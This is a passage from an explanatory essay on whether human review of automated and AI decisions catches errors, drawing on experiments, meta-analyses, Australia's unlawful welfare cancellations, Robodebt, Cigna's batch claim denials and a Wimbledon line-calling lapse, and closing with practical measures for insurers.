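Discrimination may show up only across many decisions, unlike a swapped date, which is visible in a single file. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether professionals would correct such discrimination. The researchers, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany.

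Each professional made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people. Those for the job had earlier added up numbers, and those for the loan had decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done well. A third of the professionals had no AI, a third got recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got them from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the professionals which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

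The professionals followed the fair and generic models equally. Without AI, they tended to favour women. The fair model removed that tendency, while the generic model led them to discriminate against women instead, and also against Italians.

This happened even though the professionals mostly didn't defer to the AI. When the model clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most of them would have earned more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. An overseer can therefore disagree with a system often and still pass on its bias, because she disagrees about other things. The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices as much with an AI as without one.

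However, the experiment paid people for picking good performers, not for being fair, and the generic model was good at picking them, so the payment rewarded people for following it. The 13 professionals who gave follow-up interviews or joined workshops said that at work they also put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI. A recruiter who could face a discrimination claim might behave differently. But the result is a serious problem for any organisation that expects a warning about bias to be enough. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination.

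### Green's review and later evidence

Many policies assume that human overseers can catch an AI system's mistakes. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals. Some restricted decisions made solely by an algorithm, some relied on officials' discretion to overrule the algorithm, and some called for "meaningful" oversight. Green argued that the evidence supported none of these approaches.

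When officials overruled algorithms, they often made the decisions worse. Judges in several US jurisdictions frequently detained defendants whom the algorithm had recommended releasing. Police in London, by contrast, trusted live facial recognition too much, judging its matches correct three times as often as they were. Training people and explicitly telling them to verify a system's output didn't eliminate automation bias, and explanations sometimes increased people's trust in wrong recommendations.

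Green also criticised guidance that treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the reviewer isn't really deciding. A reviewer who has to disagree regularly to prove her independence will overrule some correct answers. He argued that if officials often need to overrule an algorithm, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

Some of Green's evidence depends on what counts as a good decision. A judge who detains a defendant against an algorithm's advice may be making a mistake, or may place more weight on public safety than the algorithm's designers did. Most of the studies also predate language models.

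*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. The paper reported the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

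In one experiment, an AI identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people alone with 55%, and people using the AI with 69%. People classifying photographs of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the same type of AI support, which was also 73% accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI, though they didn't test this explanation directly.

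These findings apply fairly well to reviewers, because a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. But it was unclear whether they would last. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

Newer evidence suggests that this pattern has persisted. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier one. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone, whether that was the person or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from a much smaller set of 171 comparisons, because most studies never tested the AI alone.

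The update does change some details. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that gave people and AI separate parts of a task, too few for a clear result. In the 2026 update, dividing the work was associated with better performance, which favours giving the dates to the system and the café to the handler over having both judge everything. Explanations from the AI were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but the earlier analysis found no effect. These comparisons can't establish cause, since studies that divide the work may differ in other ways. AI agents also selected and read the papers for the update, and the researchers checked only small samples of their work.

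If AI systems keep improving, more reviewers will lower average accuracy with their changes, as the people judging hotel reviews did. But average accuracy doesn't reflect how serious each mistake is, and neither analysis measures this. A reviewer who introduces several £50 mistakes but stops the insurer from refusing an air ambulance may still be worth having.

### What helps reviewers

The bird experiment suggests that a reviewer should know more than the system, though not necessarily about everything. A handler who reads dates less reliably than the system overall may still know that Portuguese police write the day first, which is enough to catch the error in the Lisbon claim.

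Information that the system doesn't have can also help reviewers catch its mistakes. Green mentions an exception to his conclusion, a tool that scores calls about possible child neglect or abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In 2020, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a period when a fault made the tool display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval. They had heard what the caller said, so they could judge the case without relying on the score.

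*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) examines the review of rulings against people who don't respond to a lawsuit. Reviewers with an AI assistant that cited the case documents made 62% fewer errors about the balance of a debt and 48% fewer about the debtor's address than people working alone. They also worked faster on most of the requirements. This is good evidence that the assistant helped, but a comparison with people working alone doesn't show whether reviewers caught the assistant's mistakes.

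According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem from scratch. This difference may explain some of the conflicting findings about explanations. A citation makes checking quicker because the reviewer doesn't have to search for the relevant page. For example, an insurance claims handler can look up "The report is dated 3/4, page 2", but "the theft appears to predate the policy" only repeats the AI's conclusion.

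The same research supports asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's recommendation. This reduces over-reliance and leaves a record of their own answer. It doesn't eliminate over-reliance, since the pathology experts made their own estimates first and still abandoned 38 correct judgements.

When errors are rare, even reviewers who are good at spotting them can introduce more errors than they remove. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of these errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the errors when the rating was off by four points, but only 29% when it was off by two. If claims handlers did equally well on 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong, they would catch 22 errors and object to 95 correct decisions. That is tolerable if an objection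 leads to a second look, but if it reverses the decision, the review creates more than four errors for each one it removes.

### From the laboratory to the office

Trained staff might do better than these experiments suggest. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, gained less from AI than other participants did. Staff also have reasons to be careful that volunteers lack. In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, and found no general tendency to defer to algorithms. However, the civil servants took part shortly after a national scandal over an algorithm used in childcare benefits, which may have made them unusually wary.

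Doctors at work may also copy AI suggestions less than laboratory results imply. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in real consultations, in which a statistical test could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't. That counts against wholesale copying, but the test would not detect an occasional wrong suggestion that a doctor accepted. The result would also be much the same if the doctors had ignored the chatbot.

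Mistakes are also harder to catch in office work when they are rare. In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, but a handler whose system is right 98% of the time might approve dozens of correct answers before seeing an error. The programmers' alertness seemed to fade after just one correct answer. Experience helps but doesn't solve the problem. When the advice was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong.

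Reviewers in both settings lack time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Handlers with forty seconds per claim are in much the same position.

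The researchers also showed the programmers which defects they had missed, which is feedback that many employees don't get. If a customer never complains about a wrongful rejection, the handler who signed it has no reason to think she made a mistake and will probably check the next claim the same way.

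## How have these arrangements failed in practice?

The reviewers in those experiments at least knew what they were supposed to decide. In Australia, officials handling unemployment payments went more than two years without making a decision that the law assigned to them, and a computer system made it 985 times instead. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, traced the failure to emails in which two agencies discussed one word of a bill.

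### One word in a welfare law

Australians on unemployment payments have to complete tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. The Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018, penalises people who repeatedly fail to do so without a good reason. Outside organisations called employment providers set most people's tasks and record demerits for failures. After five demerits, Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, assesses whether the person is capable of meeting the requirements. Anyone it finds capable enters the "penalty zone", where they lose one week's payment for the first failure and two weeks' for the second. After a third failure, their payment is cancelled, and they go four weeks without it and have to reapply.

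According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), an officer at Services Australia decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse for the third failure. Under the law, the decision-maker "must" cancel the payment if there was no such excuse. The officer recorded the failure, and the computer system cancelled the payment automatically. This division of work was sensible because the officer made the judgement and the computer carried out a consequence that nobody was free to change.

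On 8 April 2022, an amendment replaced "must" with "may", so an officer who found no excuse now also had to consider whether cancelling the payment was the right response. It might not be if, for example, someone missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day. But officers didn't consider this, and the computer still cancelled the payment as soon as they recorded the failure. Because the software hadn't been updated to allow for this discretion, the computer was now making a decision that a person was supposed to make.

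By the time the government paused these cancellations on 4 July 2024, 964 people had lost their payments. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025), found that 46% of them were First Nations people, who made up about 16% of those using the providers' services. Nearly a quarter of the 964 had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness or homelessness. An officer with a choice might have taken such circumstances into account.

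### Nobody compared the law with the computer

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) was responsible for both the policy and the computer system. DEWR's policy team knew that the system cancelled payments automatically, and assumed that the department's lawyers knew too. The lawyers did not consider how the new wording would affect automated cancellations, and assumed that the policy team understood what it would mean in practice.

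The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the policy team should have briefed the lawyers properly, and that the lawyers should have looked for effects beyond the policy team's stated aim. Apparently nobody had the job of comparing the finished clause with the software. The Ombudsman's recommendations included a short guide for staff setting out who is responsible for checking that automated systems comply with administrative law.

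Services Australia nearly found the problem. In April 2021, after seeing a draft of the bill, it asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. The two agencies met four days later. DEWR then wrote that the bill was meant to support existing processes, not change them, and that it understood Services Australia had identified no impacts. It added that the agencies could reassess if any emerged later.

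Services Australia relied on DEWR's account of what the bill was for and raised no further concerns. It couldn't show the Ombudsman any record of how it had answered its own question. DEWR took the lack of an objection as a sign that the bill wouldn't affect Services Australia's work. Neither agency had to record a conclusion before the bill went to parliament a month later.

DEWR expected no change because staff already restored some cancelled payments quickly when they accepted an excuse soon afterwards, and the amendment was partly meant to support this practice. The explanatory memorandum to parliament also stated that the department didn't plan to change its processes. But the same document described a power to withhold a penalty whenever it was "not the appropriate response", which covers far more than late excuses. Parliament passed this broad power, but DEWR planned only for the narrow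 change it had intended, and nobody else planned for the rest.

### Why the quality checks didn't help

Both agencies had quality checks, but none of them compared the automated step with the amended law.

DEWR tested its software before each release to confirm that it followed the department's business rules. Those rules still led to cancellation, so a system that cancelled every payment would pass the tests. The department did find ordinary programming faults, such as an error its IT staff discovered in April 2020 that kept people in the penalty zone too long. That error and a similar one affected an estimated 1,165 people, and the repairs introduced a third error that wrongly penalised another 73. The cancellation cases were different because the software worked as the department expected, but the department was wrong about what it should do.

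Services Australia's quality checkers examined whether decisions had support in legislation. But the agency assumed that the automated cancellations were lawful, so the Commonwealth Ombudsman thought the checkers were unlikely to flag them. The agency's agreement with DEWR required it to supply only "case studies" about penalties, and only when needed. As a result, DEWR had no regular evidence from Services Australia that the decisions were lawful.

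As another safeguard, the 2022 act required DEWR's secretary, the department's chief official, to issue a Digital Protections Framework covering matters such as natural justice, transparency and freedom from bias. Unlike the comparison of law and software, this task was assigned to a specific official, but it had no deadline. The secretary postponed the framework to keep it consistent with rules the government was developing for all departments. More than three years later, it still didn't exist. The Ombudsman thought the framework's safeguards could have reduced the risk of the error.

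### Ten months from warning to pause

Outside lawyers found the problem in September 2023, while advising DEWR on something else. By then it had gone unnoticed for 17 months.

DEWR took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice. A draft arrived in March 2024, and the secretary paused the cancellations in July without waiting for the final advice, which came in September. If the cancellations were spread evenly over the whole period, about 350 came after the first warning and more than 100 after the draft advice.

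The Commonwealth Ombudsman wasn't sure that DEWR should have stopped at the first warning, but concluded that it knew enough by March 2024 to act without delay. Until July, by his account, job seekers bore the risk that the department was wrong. The harm of going four weeks without money for food can't be undone, while a pause would have done DEWR little harm because it could have resumed lawful cancellations later.

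The first pause did not cover a separate provision for people who don't get back in touch with their provider within four weeks. The system wrongly cancelled another 45 people's payments under that provision, which DEWR paused on 24 September 2024. DEWR briefed the Ombudsman about the unlawful cancellations only in late November, almost five months after the first pause. In February 2025, Services Australia was still writing to people in the penalty zone to warn that another failure could lead to cancellation.

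### The providers' decisions

Everyone who lost a payment had first entered the penalty zone, usually because of a provider's series of decisions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman therefore also examined how well DEWR supervised the providers.

Services Australia officers sometimes caught providers' mistakes. Between April 2022 and July 2024, they investigated 18,170 reported failures by people in the penalty zone and rejected 27% of them after talking to the person concerned, which prevented roughly 4,900 penalties. The most common reasons were medical conditions and confusion about the requirement, such as attending on the wrong date. The officers could correct the providers because they heard facts that weren't in the file and knew that judging the excuse was their job. They didn't have the same understanding of their role in the decision to cancel.

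This check still came late and relied heavily on the job seeker. The system immediately suspended payments for anyone in the penalty zone who was reported for a failure, so people with good excuses could lose money while they explained themselves. In the files the Ombudsman examined, providers' notes were often minimal and generic. The outcome depended mostly on whether the person could explain private problems to an officer they had never met.

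From July to September 2024, Services Australia found that 51% of the people it assessed couldn't meet the requirements in their job plans. The agency objected when the Ombudsman's draft report counted these as overturned provider decisions, and the Ombudsman changed the wording. The objection is fair, because 60% of these findings depended on new information, and a provider can't act on an illness nobody has mentioned. But the Ombudsman noted that people may have given their provider this information without knowing whether anyone wrote it down.

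DEWR had its own evidence of poor decisions. Its desk reviews removed almost one in five of the failures that providers had recorded against people heading for the penalty zone, but the Ombudsman couldn't establish what DEWR did with this information. When DEWR lacked the data to rate a provider on a measure, its rules gave that provider a "moderate" score, the same score as a provider that met expectations. DEWR also told the Ombudsman that it had an app to monitor risks such as sudden rises in demerits, but later said the app wasn't finished.

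In the two years to July 2024, the department put one provider on a performance improvement plan and issued 11 warning notices. It also asked providers 85 times to explain inappropriate use of the framework, all in the last three months of that period. In 2023–24, providers suspended payments 1,373,295 times.

The Ombudsman recommended giving people in the penalty zone five days to respond before a suspension. Services Australia didn't accept this recommendation, because suspensions were a policy matter for DEWR. That describes their roles correctly, but it also means the agency dealing with the affected people can't fix a problem it sees.

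### Compensation and a staged restart

DEWR accepted all the recommendations in the first report, according to its *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report* (2025). It decided to reconsider the cases of all 964 people and compensate those whose payments would have continued if someone had used the discretion properly. By December 2025 it had recommended compensation for 651 of them, so by its own test the missing decision would have favoured the job seeker in about two-thirds of cases. By then, 604 people had been paid an average of A$1,445.

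At first, the department's own records were enough for it to recommend payment for 603 of the 964 people. It asked the other 361 for more information, and only 54 supplied any. Of those, 37 qualified, and a second check of the records added 11 more people, bringing the total to 651. People with strong cases may have been more likely to reply, but some of those who didn't reply and got nothing would probably have qualified too. The Commonwealth Ombudsman called the process unfair because people had to find evidence from up to three years earlier to correct the agencies' mistake. People also had to claim separately for further losses, such as penalties for bills they couldn't pay, and nobody had done so by 1 December 2025.

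Those 964 cases may be a small part of the problem. An analysis reported by the Guardian in September 2025 estimated that more than 300,000 Australians had lost payments illegally. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework compensation process* acknowledges that systems that did not comply with the law led to some incorrect cancellations. DEWR says it has been inviting people to claim in batches since October 2026, and that claims can include non-financial losses.

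The original cancellation power is still on hold. DEWR's secretary, Duggan, said in an August 2026 statement, *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, that it would stay paused until safeguards were in place, and expected it to return in early 2027. The government has promised to involve people in key parts of the process.

Payment cancellations for failing to reconnect with a provider resumed on 26 October 2026, while the Digital Protections Framework was still a draft. This is a much larger power, which accounted for more than 80,000 cancellations in a single year before the pause, according to the Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026). The centre and other advocacy groups argued that DEWR still hadn't shown how it would prevent unlawful decisions. Welfare groups had urged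 the government to drop the restart, The Point reported in *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026).

### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

The Australian officers didn't know they had a decision to make. At the American health insurer Cigna, doctors formally made the decisions but had little to do with them.

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It compared the code for a patient's test or treatment with the code for the diagnosis and flagged combinations that Cigna didn't consider acceptable. A company doctor then signed the denials in batches. Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

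Cigna replied that PxDx was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it sped up payment for routine, low-cost procedures. The company also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they didn't stop anyone from receiving care. But patients could still be left with the bill.

Whether care is medically necessary can depend on the patient's history, which the pair of codes checked by PxDx doesn't contain, and many American states require a doctor to take part in such decisions. A doctor who signs a denial after 1.2 seconds appears to have exercised medical judgement but hasn't. If matching codes against a fixed list had been enough to decide these claims, a doctor might have had nothing useful to add, and Cigna could have called the denials automated and defended the list.

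Appeals were also a weak safeguard. According to the investigation, Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, and it can be easier to pay a small bill than to dispute it.

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. They relied partly on their insurance plans, which said a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some claims and let others proceed.

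### Robodebt removed the investigator

Robodebt, the Australian debt recovery scheme that began in 2015, deliberately took people out of the process. Officials had long compared the income welfare recipients reported with their tax records. When the figures didn't match, a compliance officer could investigate, for example by asking an employer for payslips.

Under Robodebt, a computer system asked the recipient to explain the difference. If they didn't reply or couldn't provide evidence, the system could divide their annual income equally across the year's 26 fortnights and calculate a debt from the result. This method fails when someone's income varies. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 every fortnight, so she appears to have failed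 to report A$13,000 while on benefits.

Before the change, the government reviewed about 20,000 cases a year. Afterwards, the system could start as many as 20,000 a week. In 2021 the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

The royal commission into Robodebt concluded that removing the human element was "a key factor in the harm it did", in a passage quoted by the Commonwealth Ombudsman. But having an officer approve each averaged debt wouldn't have solved the problem, because the officer would have had the same bad evidence. At its best, the old process had someone who could find out when the money was earned. Robodebt gave that job to the recipients, some of whom had to find payslips from years earlier.

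Government lawyers advised in 2014 that the proposed use of averaging didn't fit the law. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging couldn't establish a debt. The government didn't appeal and the rulings weren't published, so they settled only those cases, and the scheme continued until late 2019.

### An umpire who didn't know the system was off

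In 2025, Wimbledon replaced its line judges with an electronic system that tracks the ball, announces when it is out, and stays silent when it is in. The chair umpire still runs the match and can step in if the system fails.

On 6 July, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova was one point from winning a game against Sonay Kartal on Centre Court, at 4–4 in the first set. Kartal hit a ball clearly beyond the baseline, but there was no call. The umpire stopped play, consulted officials and ordered the players to replay the point. Pavlyuchenkova lost the replayed point and then the game, but won the match.

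The All England Club, which runs Wimbledon, found that an operator had mistakenly switched off ball tracking on part of the court for one game. The line-calling system missed three calls in that time. The umpire made two of them himself, but nobody had told him that the system was off.

The umpire had the authority to call the third ball out too. Pavlyuchenkova said he told her afterwards that he had seen it land out. If so, he could have done more. But he was watching the match as though the line-calling system was working, and its silence could mean either that the ball was in or that the system wasn't tracking it. He would probably have watched the lines more closely if he had known he had to call them.

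The club responded by removing the operators' ability to switch off ball tracking manually. That prevents this mistake, but an umpire would still need a warning if tracking stopped for another reason.

### Four kinds of failure, and how to find them sooner

A task can move from a person to a machine, or from one person to another, without anyone noticing. In Australia, the power to cancel payments stayed with the computer after the law gave officers a choice. When Robodebt automated a calculation, it also moved the work of finding evidence from officials to the public. An organisation can check for such problems by listing every outcome the law allows and trying to produce each one in the system. In April 2022, a tester who tried to record "no excuse, but continue the payment" would have found that the system cancelled the payment anyway. For Robodebt, officials could have recalculated a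 few hundred averaged debts from payslips before sending any letters.

Nominal review is easiest to detect when it is extreme. Cigna's average review time of 1.2 seconds is strong evidence that doctors weren't reading the files, but five minutes wouldn't prove that they were. A better test is to mix some valid claims into each batch of proposed denials. If the doctors approve denying those too, their review isn't protecting patients.

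Sometimes each group relies on another to find the problem. DEWR's policy team and lawyers relied on each other, while Services Australia relied on the department's assurance that nothing would change. Each group could have listed what it expected the others to have checked and shown them the list. The policy team would have written that the lawyers understood the automation, and the lawyers could have corrected this before the bill reached parliament. Services Australia's question about "must" also needed a named person to keep it open until someone recorded an answer.

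Finally, an overseer may lack the information or the practical means to act. The Wimbledon umpire could have made the call but didn't know he needed to. The Australian officers had the legal power to spare someone from cancellation, but the system had no way for them to do so. A rehearsal can expose both problems. The tournament could have switched off tracking during a practice match to see how long the umpire took to notice. Services Australia could have given an officer a test case and asked her to stop the cancellation.

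## What makes human oversight adequate?

Human oversight is adequate when overseers have the information, time, skill and authority to detect and correct a system's errors. An organisation can easily supply some of these without the others. A rehearsal can show whether an officer is able to stop a payment from being cancelled, but not whether she would notice, on a busy afternoon, that the payment should continue.

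### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer is effective only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power means that she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot might need a stop button, while someone overseeing a university admissions tool might only need to be able to disregard its recommendations. A broken stop button gives her no causal power, and neither does an office that ignores her objections.
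- Epistemic access means that she knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would help. Her knowledge doesn't have to be perfect.
- Self-control means that she can choose an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can boredom. A person who watches a fleet of self-driving cars for hours while nothing happens will probably stop paying attention.
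- Fitting intentions mean that she wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests. A racist who overrules an admissions tool whenever it ranks people of colour highly may meet the other three conditions, but he isn't an effective overseer.

The handler who signed the rejection of the Lisbon claim had causal power because she could overturn the system's finding. But she had only forty seconds per file, which gave her very little epistemic access. The police report was available, but she needed to know that the system had misread it.

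Sterz and colleagues point out that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are also the usual conditions for moral responsibility. On their account, an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. An insurer that cuts the time a handler has to review claims therefore weakens its protection against errors and reduces her responsibility for missing them. Several people can meet the conditions at once, so the handler and the head of claims may both be responsible for the same rejection.

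Organisations can't inspect people's intentions, but they can avoid giving people reasons to have the wrong ones. Sterz and colleagues describe a recruiter who must invite the best candidates to interview and also prevent unfairness. If the only remedy for unfairness is to invite candidates who look weaker on paper, his two duties conflict. A handler whose bonus depends on how many files she closes has a similar conflict. Faas and colleagues suggest that work that motivates people makes appropriate intentions more likely, though it won't stop someone who means harm.

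Requiring overseers to explain their decisions may make them more attentive, but a handler who has to file a report only when she overrules the system has a reason to let a doubtful result stand. The insurer could remove this imbalance by also asking for a short reason on a random sample of the results she accepts.

The four conditions help explain why oversight failed. The Wimbledon umpire, for example, had causal power but lacked epistemic access. The conditions are less useful for deciding whether oversight is good enough, because each is a matter of degree. Sterz and colleagues leave open how much effectiveness a given situation requires.

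### Layers of oversight

According to the framework by Gaube and colleagues, which separates a task from its oversight, an overseer can monitor a system successfully only if the right information is available, she notices it and she interprets it correctly. The framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany.

Each of these can fail separately in the Lisbon claim. The police report might be in a system that the handler can't open. It might be on her screen but below three pages of receipts. Or she might misread 3/4 as 4 March herself. Putting the report on her screen solves only the first problem. Some programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment failed at the last step, interpretation.

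An overseer needs the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and a practical way to do it. For instance, a claims handler might be allowed to suspend all automatic rejections of Portuguese claims but never do it because the request takes an hour and she would miss her daily target.

Gaube and colleagues also divide the oversight layer into at least three layers. Real-time oversight corrects individual outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight means looking for patterns across many cases and changing the system or how people work with it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties.

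The layers of human oversight need to share information. In the claims office, the handler corrects one swapped date. An analyst sees that rejections from Lisbon have doubled and gets the supplier to repair the date reader. A compliance officer checks whether the insurer owes money to customers whose claims it has already rejected. If the handler corrects three swapped dates in a morning and doesn't tell anyone, she helps three customers but the fault continues.

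All three layers monitor the task, but the framework doesn't clearly assign anyone to oversee the overseers. It comes closest by letting systemic overseers change the conditions of people who work on the task, which would include the handler's workload because she does part of the task as well as checking the system. An insurer would do better to make overseeing its handlers a separate duty and have someone measure how many errors they catch. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so records of how diligently handlers work aren't enough.

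The insurer should also decide what it wants from its handlers. The framework describes three aims, each more demanding than the last: taking over when the system fails or reaches its limits, detecting its errors, and working with it so well that the combination beats either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the two alone, so an insurer that expects the third result should check whether it is achieving it.

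### Two handlers and 2,000 claims

Suppose the travel insurer now receives 2,000 claims a day and its AI system decides 3% of them, or 60, wrongly. The system escalates 200 claims, which include 30 of the errors. Two handlers who each work eight hours without breaks have 4.8 minutes per escalated claim.

If the handlers catch 60% of the errors they see, they correct 18, and 42 get through. If they catch 20%, they correct 6, and 54 get through. Even if they caught every error they saw, 30 would still get through, because those claims never reach them.

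| Figure | Who can change it |
|---|---|
| 3% of claims decided wrongly | Management, by choosing and correcting the system |
| 200 claims escalated, containing 30 errors | Management, by changing how the system selects claims |
| 4.8 minutes per claim | Management, by hiring staff or escalating fewer claims |
| 20% or 60% of errors caught | Handlers, partly, and management through time, information and training |

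The catch rate is the only figure handlers influence, and much of it also depends on management. A handler can choose to open the police report, but management determines whether they have ten minutes to read it or a colleague who knows Portuguese.

Improving the system can matter more than improving the review. Suppose the insurer cuts the error rate from 3% to 2%, and half of the 40 remaining errors are still among the escalated claims. If handlers catch only 20% of those 20 errors, they correct four, and 36 of the 40 get through. That is fewer than the 42 that get through with careful handlers and the original system.

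Escalating more claims without hiring more handlers can backfire. If the system escalates 400 claims containing 45 errors, the handlers have 2.4 minutes for each claim. They would have to catch 40% of the errors to correct 18, the same number as before. If the rush reduces their catch rate from 60% to 30%, they correct only 13 or 14. More customers would then get wrong decisions, even though the insurer could report that it had doubled the number of claims under human review.

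These calculations also assume that the handlers never overturn a correct decision. The 200 escalated claims include 170 that the system got right. If the handlers overturn 5% of those, they create eight or nine new errors, which is more than the six they correct when their catch rate is 20%.

### Measuring what handlers catch

The insurer can't do these sums without knowing its handlers' catch rate, and organisations rarely have good figures of this kind. In their review, Chaturvedi and colleagues found that researchers had argued for most accountability mechanisms without measuring their effects, and that there were no shared measures of accountability. Studies of the technology measured hallucination and bias, but studies of governance didn't measure oversight or redress. The evidence for most practical steps an insurer might try is therefore indirect.

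Planting errors is the most direct way to measure the catch rate. The insurer could add ten claims with known mistakes to the handlers' queue each day and make sure no customer receives the results. After 20 working days it would have 200 tests. If the handlers caught 80 of them, their true catch rate for such errors would probably be between 33% and 47%. At 4.8 minutes each, the tests would take 5% of the handlers' time.

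Overseers can also learn from the tests, as the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment seemed to learn from feedback. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who saw a system's errors during training became better at spotting them later, but note that such training has had inconsistent results.

The main weakness is that handlers may be good at catching the planted errors but bad at catching real ones. The programmers' success varied widely from one defect to another. The insurer should therefore plant copies of mistakes it has found through appeals and random checks. It should also count how many correct decisions the handlers overturn, because otherwise they could score well by objecting to everything.

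Override rates take much less work to measure, since the insurer already has the data, but they are easy to misread. Suppose one pair of handlers corrects 18 of the 30 errors and overturns no correct decisions. Another pair corrects six errors and wrongly overturns 12 correct decisions. Both pairs override the system in 18 of 200 claims, or 9%, but the first pair leaves 42 errors in the day's claims and the second leaves 66.

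A change in the override rate is still worth investigating. If it falls from 9% to 1% in a month and the system hasn't changed, the handlers may have stopped reading the files. But a target for overrides would encourage handlers to reject correct answers, as Green warned.

### Owners, changes and practice

Other measures are meant to maintain the oversight arrangement itself, such as giving each rule a named owner. The best evidence for this measure comes from failures such as the Australian payment cancellations, where nobody was responsible for comparing the software with the amended law.

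*Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) argues that reviewers see outcomes after other people have already chosen the system's objectives, data and trade-offs. It calls attaching accountability only to the outcomes the "oversight fallacy". In its example, a hypothetical city's AI platform sends more police to areas with more recorded incidents. The extra officers record more incidents there, so the system sends still more police. No single decision looks wrong, so a person who reviewed them one at a time might approve them all.

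Santoro's city is hypothetical, but the claims office has the same problem on a smaller scale. A handler can't tell from a claim file that the system should be escalating 300 claims a day instead of 200. Somebody has to be responsible for that number, know why it was chosen and have the authority to change it. The IAPP reports that companies often point to an organisation chart as proof of human oversight, but a chart doesn't show which rules a person can change or when they last checked them.

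Owners also need to know when to check. Changes in the law or company policy are obvious times to do so, but the AI system itself can also change. Chaturvedi and colleagues note that model providers update their models after release, and that the companies using them change the models' instructions and the documents they search. A regulator may therefore inspect a version that is no longer running a week later. Santoro would add reviews and automatic pauses when performance declines or results fall outside the expected range.

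The insurer could keep 500 old claims with known correct results and run them through the system after every change. If the error rate had doubled from 3% to 6%, about 30 claims would come out wrong instead of 15. This test only works if someone updates the correct results when the rules change, which nobody did for the Australian software tests.

Giving people some routine cases is meant to prevent the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an organisation should perhaps accept a little inefficiency and assign people some tasks an AI could do. They also worry about junior staff, who usually learn from the simple work that organisations automate first. They propose giving each junior employee tasks just beyond their current ability, with an AI that helps less as they improve.

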